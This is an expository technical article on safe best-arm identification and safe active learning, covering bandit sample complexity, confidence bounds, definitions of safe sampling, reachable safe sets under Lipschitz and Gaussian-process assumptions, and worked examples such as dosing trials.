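# Safe best-arm identification and safe active learning under unknown constraints

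## Finding the best option from noisy samples, and what a safety limit changes

In safe best-arm identification, a problem in statistics and machine learning, a learner faces a set of options, each with an unknown average payoff and an unknown hazard. It must find the option with the highest average payoff among those whose hazard stays within a known limit. The learner can find out about an option only by trying it, which gives a noisy reading, and it must not try an option that breaks the limit. Safe active learning has the same restriction, but the goal is to estimate an unknown function or the permitted region itself.

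In a dosing trial, for example, a doctor looks for the most effective drug without giving any patient a toxic dose. Engineers calibrating an engine on a test bench must likewise avoid control settings that would wreck it. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, describe a telecommunications company that must maintain a minimum quality of service while it tests power settings on its base stations.

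*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes safety limits from ordinary design requirements. Breaking a design requirement makes the result useless, but breaking a safety limit may destroy the equipment or kill someone, so a learner needs evidence that a trial is safe before running it. Most of the tools for getting that evidence come from the older problem of finding the best option when no trial is dangerous.

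### Options, readings and the decision to stop

The older problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with one lever each. There are K options, called arms. Option a has an unknown mean reward μ_a, and each time the learner samples that option, it observes μ_a plus fresh random noise. In the examples below, the noise has variance 1 and is Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, trace the model to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials, and the search for the best arm to the "ranking and identification" problems that statisticians began studying in the 1950s.

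In a bandit problem, the goal may be to collect as much reward as possible along the way. Performance is then measured by regret, the reward lost by not playing the best option from the start. In best-arm identification, the goal is only to name the best option at the end.

These aims conflict. According to Jamieson's lecture notes, *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits* (2021), a learner that minimises regret over T rounds should sample an inferior option only about 2 log(T)/gap² times, where the gap is the difference between that option's mean and the best mean, and log is the natural logarithm. With a gap of 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 115 samples. Nearly all the other rounds go to the option the learner already favours, so evidence against the inferior one grows very slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bubeck and colleagues that sampling strategies built to minimise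 regret do poorly at recommending an option when the number of samples is fixed.

In the fixed-confidence version of identification, someone sets an acceptable error probability δ, say 0.05, and the learner tries to get by with as few samples as it can. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, describe a strategy by its sampling rule, which picks the next option from the readings so far, its stopping rule, which ends the experiment, and its decision rule, which names the winner. The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of means with a single best option: the probability of naming a wrong one is at most δ. The number of samples that this takes is the sample complexity. (The other common version fixes the number of samples and asks for the smallest error.)

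### Why two options take about 1/gap² samples to tell apart

Suppose two options have means 1.0 and 0.6, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, two and a half times the gap between the means. A learner that compared one reading from each option would pick the wrong option 39% of the time. Averaging more readings helps, but slowly. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. A gap half as wide requires an error half as large, so the number of readings needed grows as the inverse square of the gap.

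To turn this into a guarantee, the learner needs a bound on how far an average can be from its true mean. For sub-Gaussian noise of variance 1, the chance that an average of n readings is more than w above its true mean is at most exp(−nw²/2), and the same bound holds for being more than w below it. The range within w of the average is a confidence interval of half-width w.

Jamieson analyzes the simplest plan, which is to sample each option n times and pick the one with the higher average. This plan picks the better option if each average differs from its true mean by less than half the gap between the two true means. In the example, half the gap is 0.2, so the better option's average stays above 0.8 and the other's stays below it.

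Four things can spoil the plan, because each of the two averages can stray upwards or downwards. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on one another. This is the union bound, and almost every safety proof in the field leans on it. It lets the learner allow each of the four events a probability of δ/4. Setting exp(−nw²/2) = δ/4 with w = gap/2 gives

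n = 8 log(4/δ) / gap² samples per option.

For a gap of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, this is 8 × 4.38 / 0.16, or 220 samples per option and 440 in all. Halving the gap to 0.2 raises the number per option to 877. Reducing the error probability has a smaller effect. At a gap of 0.4, cutting it tenfold to 0.005 raises the number from 220 to only 335. The number per option also grows slowly as options are added. With K options, the union bound covers 2K events and the logarithm becomes log(2K/δ), so twenty options with a smallest gap of 0.4 and δ = 0.05 need 335 samples each.

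To see how much of the 440 could be slack, we can compare it with Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound on the average number of samples needed by any strategy that keeps the δ guarantee. The bound depends on the false world that is hardest to tell from the true one. In this example, both options have a mean of about 0.8 in that world, with the wrong one slightly ahead. A reading from either option supplies on average 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units of evidence against that world, measured by the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An error probability of 5% requires 2.65 units, so every strategy needs at least about 132 samples in all, on average.

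The comparison with 440 is a little unfair, because the simple plan uses the gap to set n and a real learner does not know the gap. A learner that knew it could use the exact normal tables and stop after 34 samples per option. That is below the lower bound but does not contradict it, since the bound covers only strategies that are right whatever the gap is.

A learner that doesn't know the gap has to check the data as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance. If the learner checks the interval after every reading, without end, it is certain to miss the true value at some point, because the running sum of the noise eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

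The solution is to divide the error probability over time as well as over options. In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) allow the check at time t an error probability proportional to δ/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, and the interval widens only by a logarithm of t. Intervals that are valid at all times at once matter even more under a safety limit, because the learner consults them before every trial and one failure can mean an accident.

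For two Gaussian options, Kaufmann and colleagues analyse a stopping rule that Robbins proposed in 1970. The learner alternates between the options and stops after t total readings if the two sums differ by more than √(2tβ), where β = ((t+1)/t) log((t+1)/(2δ)). In the example, if the observed gap equals its true value of 0.4, the learner stops after about 420 readings. It therefore needs no more readings than under the crude plan, and it no longer has to know the gap. As δ shrinks, the expected total approaches 8 log(1/δ)/gap², and Kaufmann and colleagues show that no strategy can do better in the limit.

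With more than two options, the learner can save samples by dropping poor ones early. In the successive elimination method of Even-Dar and colleagues, the learner samples every remaining option once per round and discards an option when its average falls two confidence-interval half-widths below the highest average. Options close to the best therefore take longer to eliminate. The total number of samples is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior options, times a logarithmic factor. An option 0.1 below the best needs about sixteen times as many samples as one 0.4 below it.

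Garivier and Kaufmann get closer to the lower bound with a method called Track-and-Stop. The learner uses its current estimates to compute what share of the samples each option should get, then samples to move towards those shares. It stops when the data are much more likely if the leading option is best than under any scenario where another option equals or beats it. For very small δ, the method reaches the lower bound exactly for yes-or-no rewards and can get arbitrarily close to it for the wider family of distributions they treat.

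### Options that share information

So far, sampling one option has given the learner no information about the others. This is wasteful when options are similar, and it would make the problem unsolvable for a continuous range of doses or settings. It would also rule out safe exploration, because the learner could judge how dangerous an untried option is only by trying it.

The simplest link between options is linear. Each option is a vector x of d known numbers, and its mean reward is θᵀx, the sum of those numbers weighted by an unknown vector θ that all options share. Every reading therefore gives the learner information about θ, and so about every option. After sampling x₁, …, x_n, the learner estimates θ by least squares and forms the matrix A = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ, which measures how much it has sampled in each direction. If it fixed its choices in advance, the upper confidence bound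 for option x lies √(xᵀA⁻¹x) · √(2 log(1/δ)) above the estimate. When x lies in a direction with many readings, xᵀA⁻¹x is small and the interval is narrow, even if x itself has never been sampled. If the learner chooses options based on earlier readings, it needs a wider region. Shang and colleagues use a known ellipsoid around the estimate that contains θ at all times with probability 1 − δ.

The 1/gap² law still holds in a changed form. In the lower bound that *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) starts from, the number of samples needed to rule out a rival is proportional to (x* − x)ᵀA⁻¹(x* − x)/gap², where x* is the best option, x is the rival, and A is now scaled to one sample. This number depends on how precisely the samples estimate the difference between the two options. Sampling an option that is clearly not the best can therefore help, if its readings make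 that estimate more precise.

Many hazards do not follow a straight line, and for those the usual tool is the Gaussian process, a probability model over whole functions. Before any data, the model treats the values of the unknown function f at any set of points as jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at x and x′ move together. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for points several lengths ℓ apart. With readings y₁, …, y_n at x₁, …, x_n, noise variance s² and a prior mean of zero, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean and variance at every x:

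m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the measured points, K is the table of kernel values among the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the square root of v(x). Kim and colleagues give the confidence band in its usual form, m(x) ± β σ(x), where β sets how cautious the learner is. Some algorithms also intersect each new band with the earlier ones, so the bounds never loosen.

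In a one-dimensional example with setting x and ℓ = 1, the learner measures only at x = 0, a hundred times, and gets an average reading of 0.5 with noise variance 0.01. With β = 2, the band is 0.50 ± 0.20 at x = 0 and widens on both sides. It is 0.44 ± 0.96 at x = 0.5 and 0.30 ± 1.59 at x = 1, and by x = 3 it is back at the prior, 0 ± 2, as if there had been no measurement. If the curve is a hazard with a limit of 1, the learner can step with confidence only to about x = 0.24, where the top of the band reaches the limit. Measuring there narrows the band at that point and a little further out.

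The confidence band depends on the kernel. A learner that assumes too large a lengthscale ℓ gets a band that is too narrow and will step too far. Even with the right kernel, β = 2 gives about 95% confidence only at a single point. A guarantee that covers all points and all times needs a larger β, just as an interval that is checked repeatedly needs to be wider.

### Two drugs and a toxicity limit

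In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) model a dosing trial in a form simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, the learner picks a drug and a dose, then gets one noisy reading of effect and one of toxicity. Effect and toxicity both grow in proportion to the dose, and each drug has its own slope for each.

In a numerical example, drug A has an effect of 1.0 and a toxicity of 1.0 per unit of dose, while drug B has an effect of 0.9 and a toxicity of 1.5 per unit. The limit on toxicity is c = 1. The largest safe dose is the limit divided by the toxicity slope, which is 1 unit for drug A and two thirds of a unit for drug B. At those doses the effects are 1.0 and 0.6, so drug A is better by 0.4. The learner knows the limit and a low dose of each drug that is sure to be safe, but it knows none of the slopes. It must identify the better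 drug without overdosing anyone, where an overdose is a dose whose average toxicity exceeds 1. For example, 0.8 units of drug B is an overdose because its average toxicity is 1.2, even if the patient's own reading is low.

If the learner knew the largest safe dose of each drug, it would only have to compare effects of 1.0 and 0.6, which would take 220 patients per drug. Otherwise, it must also learn about the toxicity slopes. If drug B had a toxicity of 0.9 per unit instead of 1.5, its best safe effect would be 1.0 and the drugs would tie, so the learner can't rank them from effect readings alone. Comparing the drugs at equal doses isn't enough either. If drug B's toxicity stayed at 1.5 but its effect slope were 1.2, it would look better than drug A at every shared dose, yet its best safe effect would be 0.8, compared with 1.0 for drug A.

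This holds even for a learner that may overdose patients during the trial and only has to recommend a safe option at the end. Banning overdoses during the trial also restricts which options the learner can sample. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the ideal allocation gives every option a positive share of the samples, and Track-and-Stop keeps resampling every option in case the early readings were misleading. A safety limit forbids some of those samples, and at the start the learner cannot tell which. In the trial it has to begin at low doses, where the signal is weakest. A reading at a dose of 0.1 gives a slope estimate ten times as noisy as a reading at a dose of 1, so the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many patients. The learner can raise the dose only to levels that toxicity readings at lower doses indicate are safe.

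## What it means never to sample an unsafe point, and when that is possible

The ban on overdoses has at least four precise definitions, which differ widely in how many patients a trial can harm and still comply. In each, g(x) is the average hazard of option x, c is the limit, and x_t is the option the learner samples at step t.

### Four requirements

A safe-output requirement covers only the final recommendation. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner return an option whose hazard is at most c + ε and whose reward is within ε of the best safe option's. The learner may sample any option during the experiment, safe or not. Their examples are strategies for bidding in auctions and managing stock, where a trial that breaks a constraint may cost money but does not injure anyone.

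Joint safe sampling covers every measurement in the experiment at once:

P(g(x_t) ≤ c for every t until the learner stops) ≥ 1 − δ

"Safe sampling" without further qualification means never sampling an unsafe point. The requirement also makes sense when there is no best option to find. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter et al. (2015) prove an upper bound on the probability of failure for a learner that explores an unknown function.

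Per-sample safety is a condition on each measurement separately:

P(g(x_t) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ′ for each t

Safety up to a tolerance replaces the limit c with c + ε_safe, so the learner may slightly exceed c. Wang and colleagues allow this in the version of their dosing trial where toxicity need not be proportional to the dose.

Suppose a learner takes 500 measurements, each safe with probability 0.99. The expected number of violations is 500 × 0.01 = 5. If the violations are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A drug trial can therefore meet a 99% per-sample safety requirement and still be almost certain to overdose at least one patient.

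In practice, violations are rarely independent, because the same early readings justify many later samples. Suppose a doctor uses early readings to choose a single dose, which has a 1% chance of being too high, and gives it to 500 patients. Each patient is again safe with probability 0.99, and the expected number of overdoses is again 5, but now there is a 99% chance of no overdoses and a 1% chance of 500. Both trials meet the per-sample requirement, but only the single-dose trial meets a joint requirement of 99%.

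The joint requirement also has a weakness, because one overdose counts as the same failure as 500. A learner that is jointly safe with probability 0.95 could break the limit at all 500 steps in the remaining 5% of experiments. Its expected number of violations would then be 25, five times the number under the per-sample rule. The joint requirement also doesn't limit how far the hazard may exceed c.

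Moving from a per-sample to a joint guarantee requires only a moderately larger safety margin. By the union bound, a learner that allows each of the 500 measurements a failure probability of 0.05/500 = 0.0001 has at most a 5% chance of any violation, whether or not the violations are independent. With sub-Gaussian noise and a per-measurement failure probability of δ′, the learner must add √(2 log(1/δ′)) standard errors to an estimated hazard. This margin grows from 3.03 standard errors at δ′ = 0.01 to 4.29 at δ′ = 0.0001, and doubling the number of readings returns it to its original width. If the number of measurements is not fixed in advance, the learner can divide δ over an infinite sequence of measurements, as in ordinary best-arm identification.

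Shang and colleagues use both kinds of guarantee. They set a joint level δ_s for the whole experiment and a separate level δ′_s for the margin at each pull. (Their formula for the joint condition has a union sign over the pulls, which taken literally would require only one safe pull. They must mean an intersection.)

A tolerance is reasonable for a hazard that worsens gradually, such as nausea, but not for one that wrecks an engine as soon as it passes the limit. Running a tolerant algorithm with c − ε_safe in place of c always makes it strict. It then finds the best option among those with a hazard of at most c − ε_safe, which may be worse than the best safe option. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable under noise, because if an option's hazard is exactly c, the top of a valid confidence interval never falls below c, however many readings the learner takes.

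Papers on constrained bandits often limit the average hazard, which still allows a learner to sample unsafe options. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives an example with two options. One has reward 1/2 and hazard 0, and the other has reward 1 and hazard 1. If the limit on average hazard is 0.1, the best plan for 500 patients gives the harmful option to 50 of them. A learner that picks the harmful option with probability 0.1 each time meets the limit in expectation for every patient, but still harms about 50. Chen and colleagues point out that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good in a clinical trial.

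### Safe algorithms defined

In the dosing trial of Wang and colleagues, let g_i(a) be the hazard of drug i at dose a, and let i* be the drug with the highest effect at a safe dose. They define three properties of an algorithm:

- It is δ-safe if, with probability 1 − δ, it only ever samples doses with g_i(a) ≤ c.
- It is δ-PAC if it outputs a drug î with P(î = i*) ≥ 1 − δ. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", although the answer here has to be exactly right.)
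- It is δ-PAC safe if it is both δ-safe and δ-PAC.

A learner can easily be δ-safe by always giving the lowest dose, and it can be δ-PAC if it ignores the limit while sampling. It is difficult to be both, especially for every combination of hazards and rewards that the model permits, which is necessary because the learner does not know which one it faces.

The definitions bound the probability of each kind of failure separately by δ, so on their own they guarantee only that a trial is both safe and correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Wang and colleagues prove a joint guarantee of 1 − δ for their linear algorithm. Shang and colleagues set a separate error level for each kind of failure, which makes sense when an overdose is much worse than a wrong recommendation.

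In Wang and colleagues' definition, the learner outputs a drug, not a dose. A doctor who learns that drug A is best may still have to sample further to find its largest safe dose. When the learner outputs a single option or setting, that output has to be safe too. Safe sampling doesn't ensure this, because the learner could recommend something it never tried.

### Why unrelated options make the task impossible

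Suppose a learner has two options. It knows that option a is safe and has a reward of 0.5, but it knows nothing about option b. In one possible world, b has a reward of 1 and a hazard below the limit, so b is the best safe option. In a second world, b has the same reward but a hazard above the limit, so a is the best safe option.

The argument needs three premises:

1. The options are unrelated, so readings from a have the same distribution in both worlds.
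2. The learner has no source of information about b except readings.
3. The algorithm has to be δ-PAC safe in both worlds.

The learner's data have the same distribution in both worlds until it samples b, so the probability that it ever samples b is the same in both. In the world where b is unsafe, sampling b is a violation, so this probability is at most δ. It is therefore also at most δ in the world where b is safe.

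In the remaining runs the learner never samples b, so its data look the same in both worlds. In the world where b is unsafe, it may recommend b with probability at most δ. In the world where b is safe, it therefore recommends b with probability at most 2δ, with at most δ coming from runs in which it sampled b and at most δ from the others. But to be δ-PAC it must recommend b there with probability at least 1 − δ, which is possible only if δ is at least 1/3. With δ = 0.05, the learner names the best option in that world at most 10% of the time, instead of the required 95% or more.

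This argument does not depend on the number of measurements. In ordinary best-arm identification, a small gap requires more measurements, but enough of them will identify the best arm. Here, measuring option a more than once does not help.

Without a known safe starting point, the learner's first measurement may be a violation. Without some regularity in the hazard, the learner cannot infer that an option is safe before trying it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) identify both obstacles in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) describe an extreme case they call the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions has an unbounded positive reward, the other has an unbounded negative reward, and the learner can do no better than guess.

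Some researchers still treat the options as unrelated but allow some unsafe trials. Chen and colleagues let the learner try every option once and drop an option when the evidence shows that it is unsafe. Suppose the limit on the probability of a side effect is 0.3, and an unsafe option has a probability of 0.5 and a higher reward than any safe one. The leading term of their bound on the number of times the learner uses that option in T rounds is log(T) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, which is 0.087. For 10,000 rounds, this term is about 106. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, also count unsafe trials rather than forbid them. Their rule detects all the unsafe options in a finite expected number of rounds but sometimes discards safe ones. Such results are useful when a violation does minor harm, such as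 causing a headache, but not when the first violation ends the experiment.

### What each assumption adds

To never sample an unsafe point, the learner needs some prior knowledge about hazards. Liaw and Plaut sort the literature by what that knowledge is. At one extreme, the learner knows the constraint exactly. In another group of papers, it can ask a human mentor before it does something unfamiliar. Papers on best-arm identification and safe active learning mostly assume a safe starting point and some link between the hazards of different options.

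The learner starts from a safe seed, one or more options that it knows to be safe before it begins. In medicine, the seed might be a very low dose. In a film-recommendation test in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), the seed for one user was a single film that the user had rated 5 out of 5. A seed by itself lets the learner sample only the seed. It also helps if the seed is well below the limit. Liaw and Plaut note that bandit methods with a safe fallback action usually require knowing how far that action is below the limit, and that their performance bounds get worse as this margin shrinks.

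Adjustable dose levels give every option its own seed, as in the dosing trial. Shang and colleagues assume one known level at which every option is safe. The learner can then sample option b from the impossibility argument at a low dose. They write that without such changes to the usual problem "nothing meaningful can be done". Chen and colleagues observe that linear bandit methods with a hard limit in every round depend on a continuous range of this kind and do not carry over to a plain list of options. The learner also needs to know how the hazard at a low dose relates to the hazard at a higher one.

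Linearity is the strongest such link, because a reading at any dose gives information about every other dose, however far away. Suppose the true toxicity slope is 1, the limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 readings at a dose of 0.1, the standard error of the slope is 0.1. If the estimate is close to 1 and the learner adds a margin of two standard errors, it can go straight to a dose of about 1/1.2, or 0.83, without testing anything in between.

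A Lipschitz bound is much weaker. It says only that the hazard cannot change faster than a known rate L:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between two options. If the top of the confidence interval at x is u(x), every option within a distance of (c − u(x))/L is safe. Beyond that distance the learner can't tell.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the bound helps little far from the seed. In their model, the learner sees an input and either acts or abstains, and abstaining always earns 0. Acting is known to be good at one point, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose there are T rounds and all the inputs lie at distance T. Acting could then earn 1 every time, or it could lose LT − 1 every time. A learner that always abstains misses a total reward of T in the first case, and a learner that acts even once loses about LT in the second. No strategy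 can keep the average loss per round close to zero in both cases, because the learner can tell them apart only by taking the risk, as with the two unrelated options.

Monotonicity means that the hazard rises with the dose, so if a dose is safe, all lower doses are too. This means the safe doses of a drug form a single interval, and the learner never has to cross an unsafe range to reach a better safe dose. But monotonicity alone does not show that any higher dose is safe, because the hazard could be 0.2 up to a dose of 1 and jump to 5 just above it. Wang and colleagues therefore add a Lipschitz bound.

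With a Gaussian process prior, the learner certifies x as safe when the top of the band, m(x) + βσ(x), is at most c. To get a guarantee that holds whatever the true hazard is, most authors assume a bound B on the hazard's norm in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how rough the function is. Turchetta and colleagues point out that this assumption implies a Lipschitz bound with rate L = B and distance √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)), which is small when the kernel treats two points as similar. The user has to choose a kernel and a value for B instead of guessing L.

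### The reachable safe set

With a seed and a Lipschitz bound, the learner can work outwards. It measures the seed, certifies the options close to it, measures those, and so on. Sui and colleagues turn this into a definition of everything a learner could ever certify. In their paper a single function is both the reward and the measure of safety, and an option is safe if its value is high enough. For a separate hazard with an upper limit, their one-step expansion operator becomes

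R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) + ε + L · d(x′, x) ≤ c for some x′ in S}

This is the set of options that the learner can certify once it knows the hazard on S to within ε. The definition allows this error because noisy readings never determine a hazard exactly. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the seed S₀, gives larger and larger sets. Their limit R̄_ε(S₀), called the closure, is the reachable safe set. The learner cannot compute it at the start because its definition uses the true hazard, but it is the benchmark for what the learner eventually achieves.

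No safe learner that knows the hazard only to within ε can certify that an option outside the reachable set is safe. For each such option, another hazard function obeys the same Lipschitz bound, differs from the true one by at most ε on the reachable set, and puts that option above the limit.

For a one-dimensional example, let x range from 0 to 10, let the limit be c = 1, and let the hazard be g(x) = 1.25 − 0.25|x − 5|. The hazard is 0 at both ends and 1.25 in the middle, so only settings strictly between 4 and 6 are unsafe. The reward has a peak of 1.2 at x = 3 and another of 2.0 at x = 8. The best safe setting is therefore x = 8, where the hazard is 0.5, well below the limit.

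The learner starts from a seed at x = 0, with L = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. The hazard at the seed is 0, so the learner can certify every x with 0.05 + 0.5x ≤ 1, up to x = 1.9. The hazard at 1.9 is 0.475, so the learner can certify another 0.95, up to 2.85. The next two limits are 3.33 and 3.56. Each step is half as long as the one before, and the edge approaches 3.8, where the hazard is 0.95. The best setting in the reachable set is x = 3, with a reward of 1.2.

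More accurate measurements don't help much. Reducing ε to 0.01 moves the edge only from 3.8 to 3.96. Even if the learner knew the hazard exactly from 0 to 4, the Lipschitz bound would allow a hazard as high as 3 at x = 8. For instance, g(x) = 0.25x matches the true hazard up to x = 4 but equals 2 at x = 8. A learner that skipped over the gap would find the best setting under the true hazard but cause an accident if the hazard were g.

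The same thing happens with any unsafe gap on a line. A reading at x′ certifies as safe every setting within a certain distance of x′. If it certified a setting on the far side of the gap, it would also certify the settings in the gap, which are unsafe. A correct Lipschitz bound therefore never lets the learner cross the gap.

*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic oscillations, shows the same behaviour in a simulation. It uses SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, to minimise a curve that has safe regions from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and its lowest point at 14. SafeOpt started in the left-hand region, found the minimum there and never reached 14. It could have done so if the seed had included settings near 14.

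The reachable set depends not only on the hazard but also on the seed, the accuracy ε and, when the options are separate points, the value of L. In the worked example, a seed at x = 10 gives a reachable set from 6.2 to 10, which contains the best setting. With a cruder accuracy of ε = 0.5, a learner starting from 0 gets only as far as 2 and misses even the lower peak at x = 3. If only whole-number settings are available and ε is 0.05 again, a learner with L = 0.5 certifies only 0, 1 and 2. A learner with L = 0.25, which is still a correct bound, can also certify 3. An overly cautious bound on the rate of change can therefore keep the learner from reaching even the best setting on its own side of the gap.

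A Gaussian process can in principle certify points on the far side of the gap. If the kernel encodes that the hazard is symmetric about x = 5, readings at x = 2 also narrow the band at x = 8, and the learner can certify x = 8 without entering the gap. The safety guarantee then depends on the hazard actually being symmetric. An ordinary squared exponential kernel doesn't help in this way, because its band returns to the prior far from the data.

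The reachable set is also harder to define when only the Gaussian process certifies safety. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) explains that how the model generalises depends on each run's noisy readings, so two runs from the same seed may certify different points. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) bases the definition on what every well-behaved Gaussian process would certify. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps the operator of Sui and colleagues but replaces the ordinary distance with the kernel distance.

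### What "best" means under a safety guarantee

Because of the unsafe gap, a seed and a Lipschitz bound alone are not enough to guarantee finding the best safe option. Sui and colleagues instead prove a guarantee about the best reachable option. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample is safe and, after enough measurements, the recommended option's reward is within ε of the highest reward in R̄_ε(S₀). In the example, a learner that returned x = 3 would satisfy this guarantee, although x = 8 is also safe and its reward is two thirds higher.

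Sui and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 random functions, with 100 seeds for each, and measured regret against the best reachable value. A standard algorithm that ignored the safety limit had negative regret because it found better points outside the reachable set. Low regret by this measure therefore does not show that a safe learner came close to the best option overall.

The bandit papers with dose levels put fewer restrictions on "best". Wang and colleagues promise to find the drug with the highest safe effect among all the drugs, without limiting the comparison to what is reachable. They can do so because they assume that each drug has its own seed and that its safe doses form one interval. The difference from Sui and colleagues comes from these assumptions and does not show that their algorithm is better.

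*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) sets a more ambitious benchmark for Gaussian processes, the best of all options with a hazard of at most c − ε, however far they are from the seed set. The learner first samples at random within the seed set until its uncertainty about the best option's hazard is small enough to certify that option. This can work if the kernel strongly correlates hazards in the seed set with hazards elsewhere, as a linear kernel may. If the kernel is squared exponential and the best option is far from a small seed set, samples from the seed set reduce the uncertainty about that option too little to certify it, however long the first phase lasts.

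A recommendation is thus incomplete without the seed, the assumed smoothness and the accuracy behind it. Two teams that start from different seeds can return different "best" settings and both be right. A team that suspects a better region elsewhere cannot reach it by taking more measurements from the old seed. It needs a second seed, a stronger assumption that it has reason to believe, or some way to make a risky trial harmless. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for learning on robots, takes the last approach. The learner also searches outside the region it has certified, in experiments that may have to stop early. This enlarges the reachable set, but the guarantee is still relative to that set, so the learner is sure to approach the global optimum only if the set contains it.

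## Finding the best permitted option when forbidden ones may be tested

Some trials of a dangerous option do no harm. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, consider a car manufacturer that tests driving controllers in a simulator. A crash in the simulator hurts nobody, but the controller installed in the cars has to be safe. In this setting, the learner may sample any option but must recommend a safe one at the end.

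When forbidden options may be tested, a learner can measure any option without prior information about it, so it needs neither a safe seed nor a link between the hazards of different options. It still needs extra measurements to learn the constraint.

### When only the hazard is unknown

Lindner and colleagues study the case where the learner already knows every option's reward. One of their examples is a manufacturer that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. It can calculate the calories from the recipe but has to run tastings to find out what customers like.

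Suppose three recipes have 180, 200 and 240 calories, and only the 180-calorie one falls short of 95%. To be sure of the answer, the manufacturer has to show that the 180-calorie recipe fails and that the 200-calorie recipe passes. It does not have to test the 240-calorie recipe, because the answer is the same whether customers like that recipe or not.

For linear hazards and Gaussian noise of variance 1, Lindner and colleagues prove that the average number of measurements is at least

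2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · max zᵀA⁻¹z / s(z)²

Here s(z) is the safety gap of option z, and A is the matrix of the linear model, scaled to one sample. The maximum is taken over only the best safe option and the options with at least as high a reward. The number of samples needed again scales as 1/gap², where the gap is the option's distance from the limit on either side.

The Adaptive Constraint Learning algorithm keeps a list of options that could still change the answer. It removes an option when the option's confidence interval lies wholly on one side of the limit, or when its reward is no higher than that of an option already certified as safe. In each round, the learner chooses measurements to narrow the widest interval on the list, and it stops when the list is empty. In synthetic tests, the algorithm did about as well as an oracle that chose its measurements knowing the true hazards.

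Lindner and colleagues show that subtracting a penalty for hazard from the reward and maximizing the total can fail when conditions change. In their driving simulation, when three vehicles block the road, a controller with a constraint stops, but one tuned with a penalty tries to drive through them because the reward for keeping up its speed outweighs the penalty.

### Two ways to rule out an option

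When the reward is unknown too, the learner can rule out an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that its reward is lower than that of an option already certified as safe. The comparison has to be with a certified option, because an option with a lower reward than an unsafe one may still be the best safe choice.

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate the choice with three unrelated options. The numbers in this table fit their description, with a limit of c = 1. The last two columns give roughly how many measurements each proof needs, leaving out constants and logarithms.

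| Option | Reward | Hazard | To compare its reward with option 1's | To settle its safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | – | 1/0.5² = 4 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 1/0.05² = 400 | 1/0.5² = 4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 1/0.7² ≈ 2 | 1/0.02² = 2,500 |

Option 2 is almost as good as option 1 but far over the limit, so the learner should prove it unsafe. Option 3 is barely over the limit but has a poor reward, so the learner should prove it inferior. The learner also has to certify option 1. If it uses the easier proof for options 2 and 3, the total is about 10.

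A learner that determined whether each option was safe before comparing rewards would need about 2,500 samples, nearly all of them for option 3, whose safety doesn't affect the answer. A learner that found the highest reward first would need at least 400 samples to tell options 1 and 2 apart.

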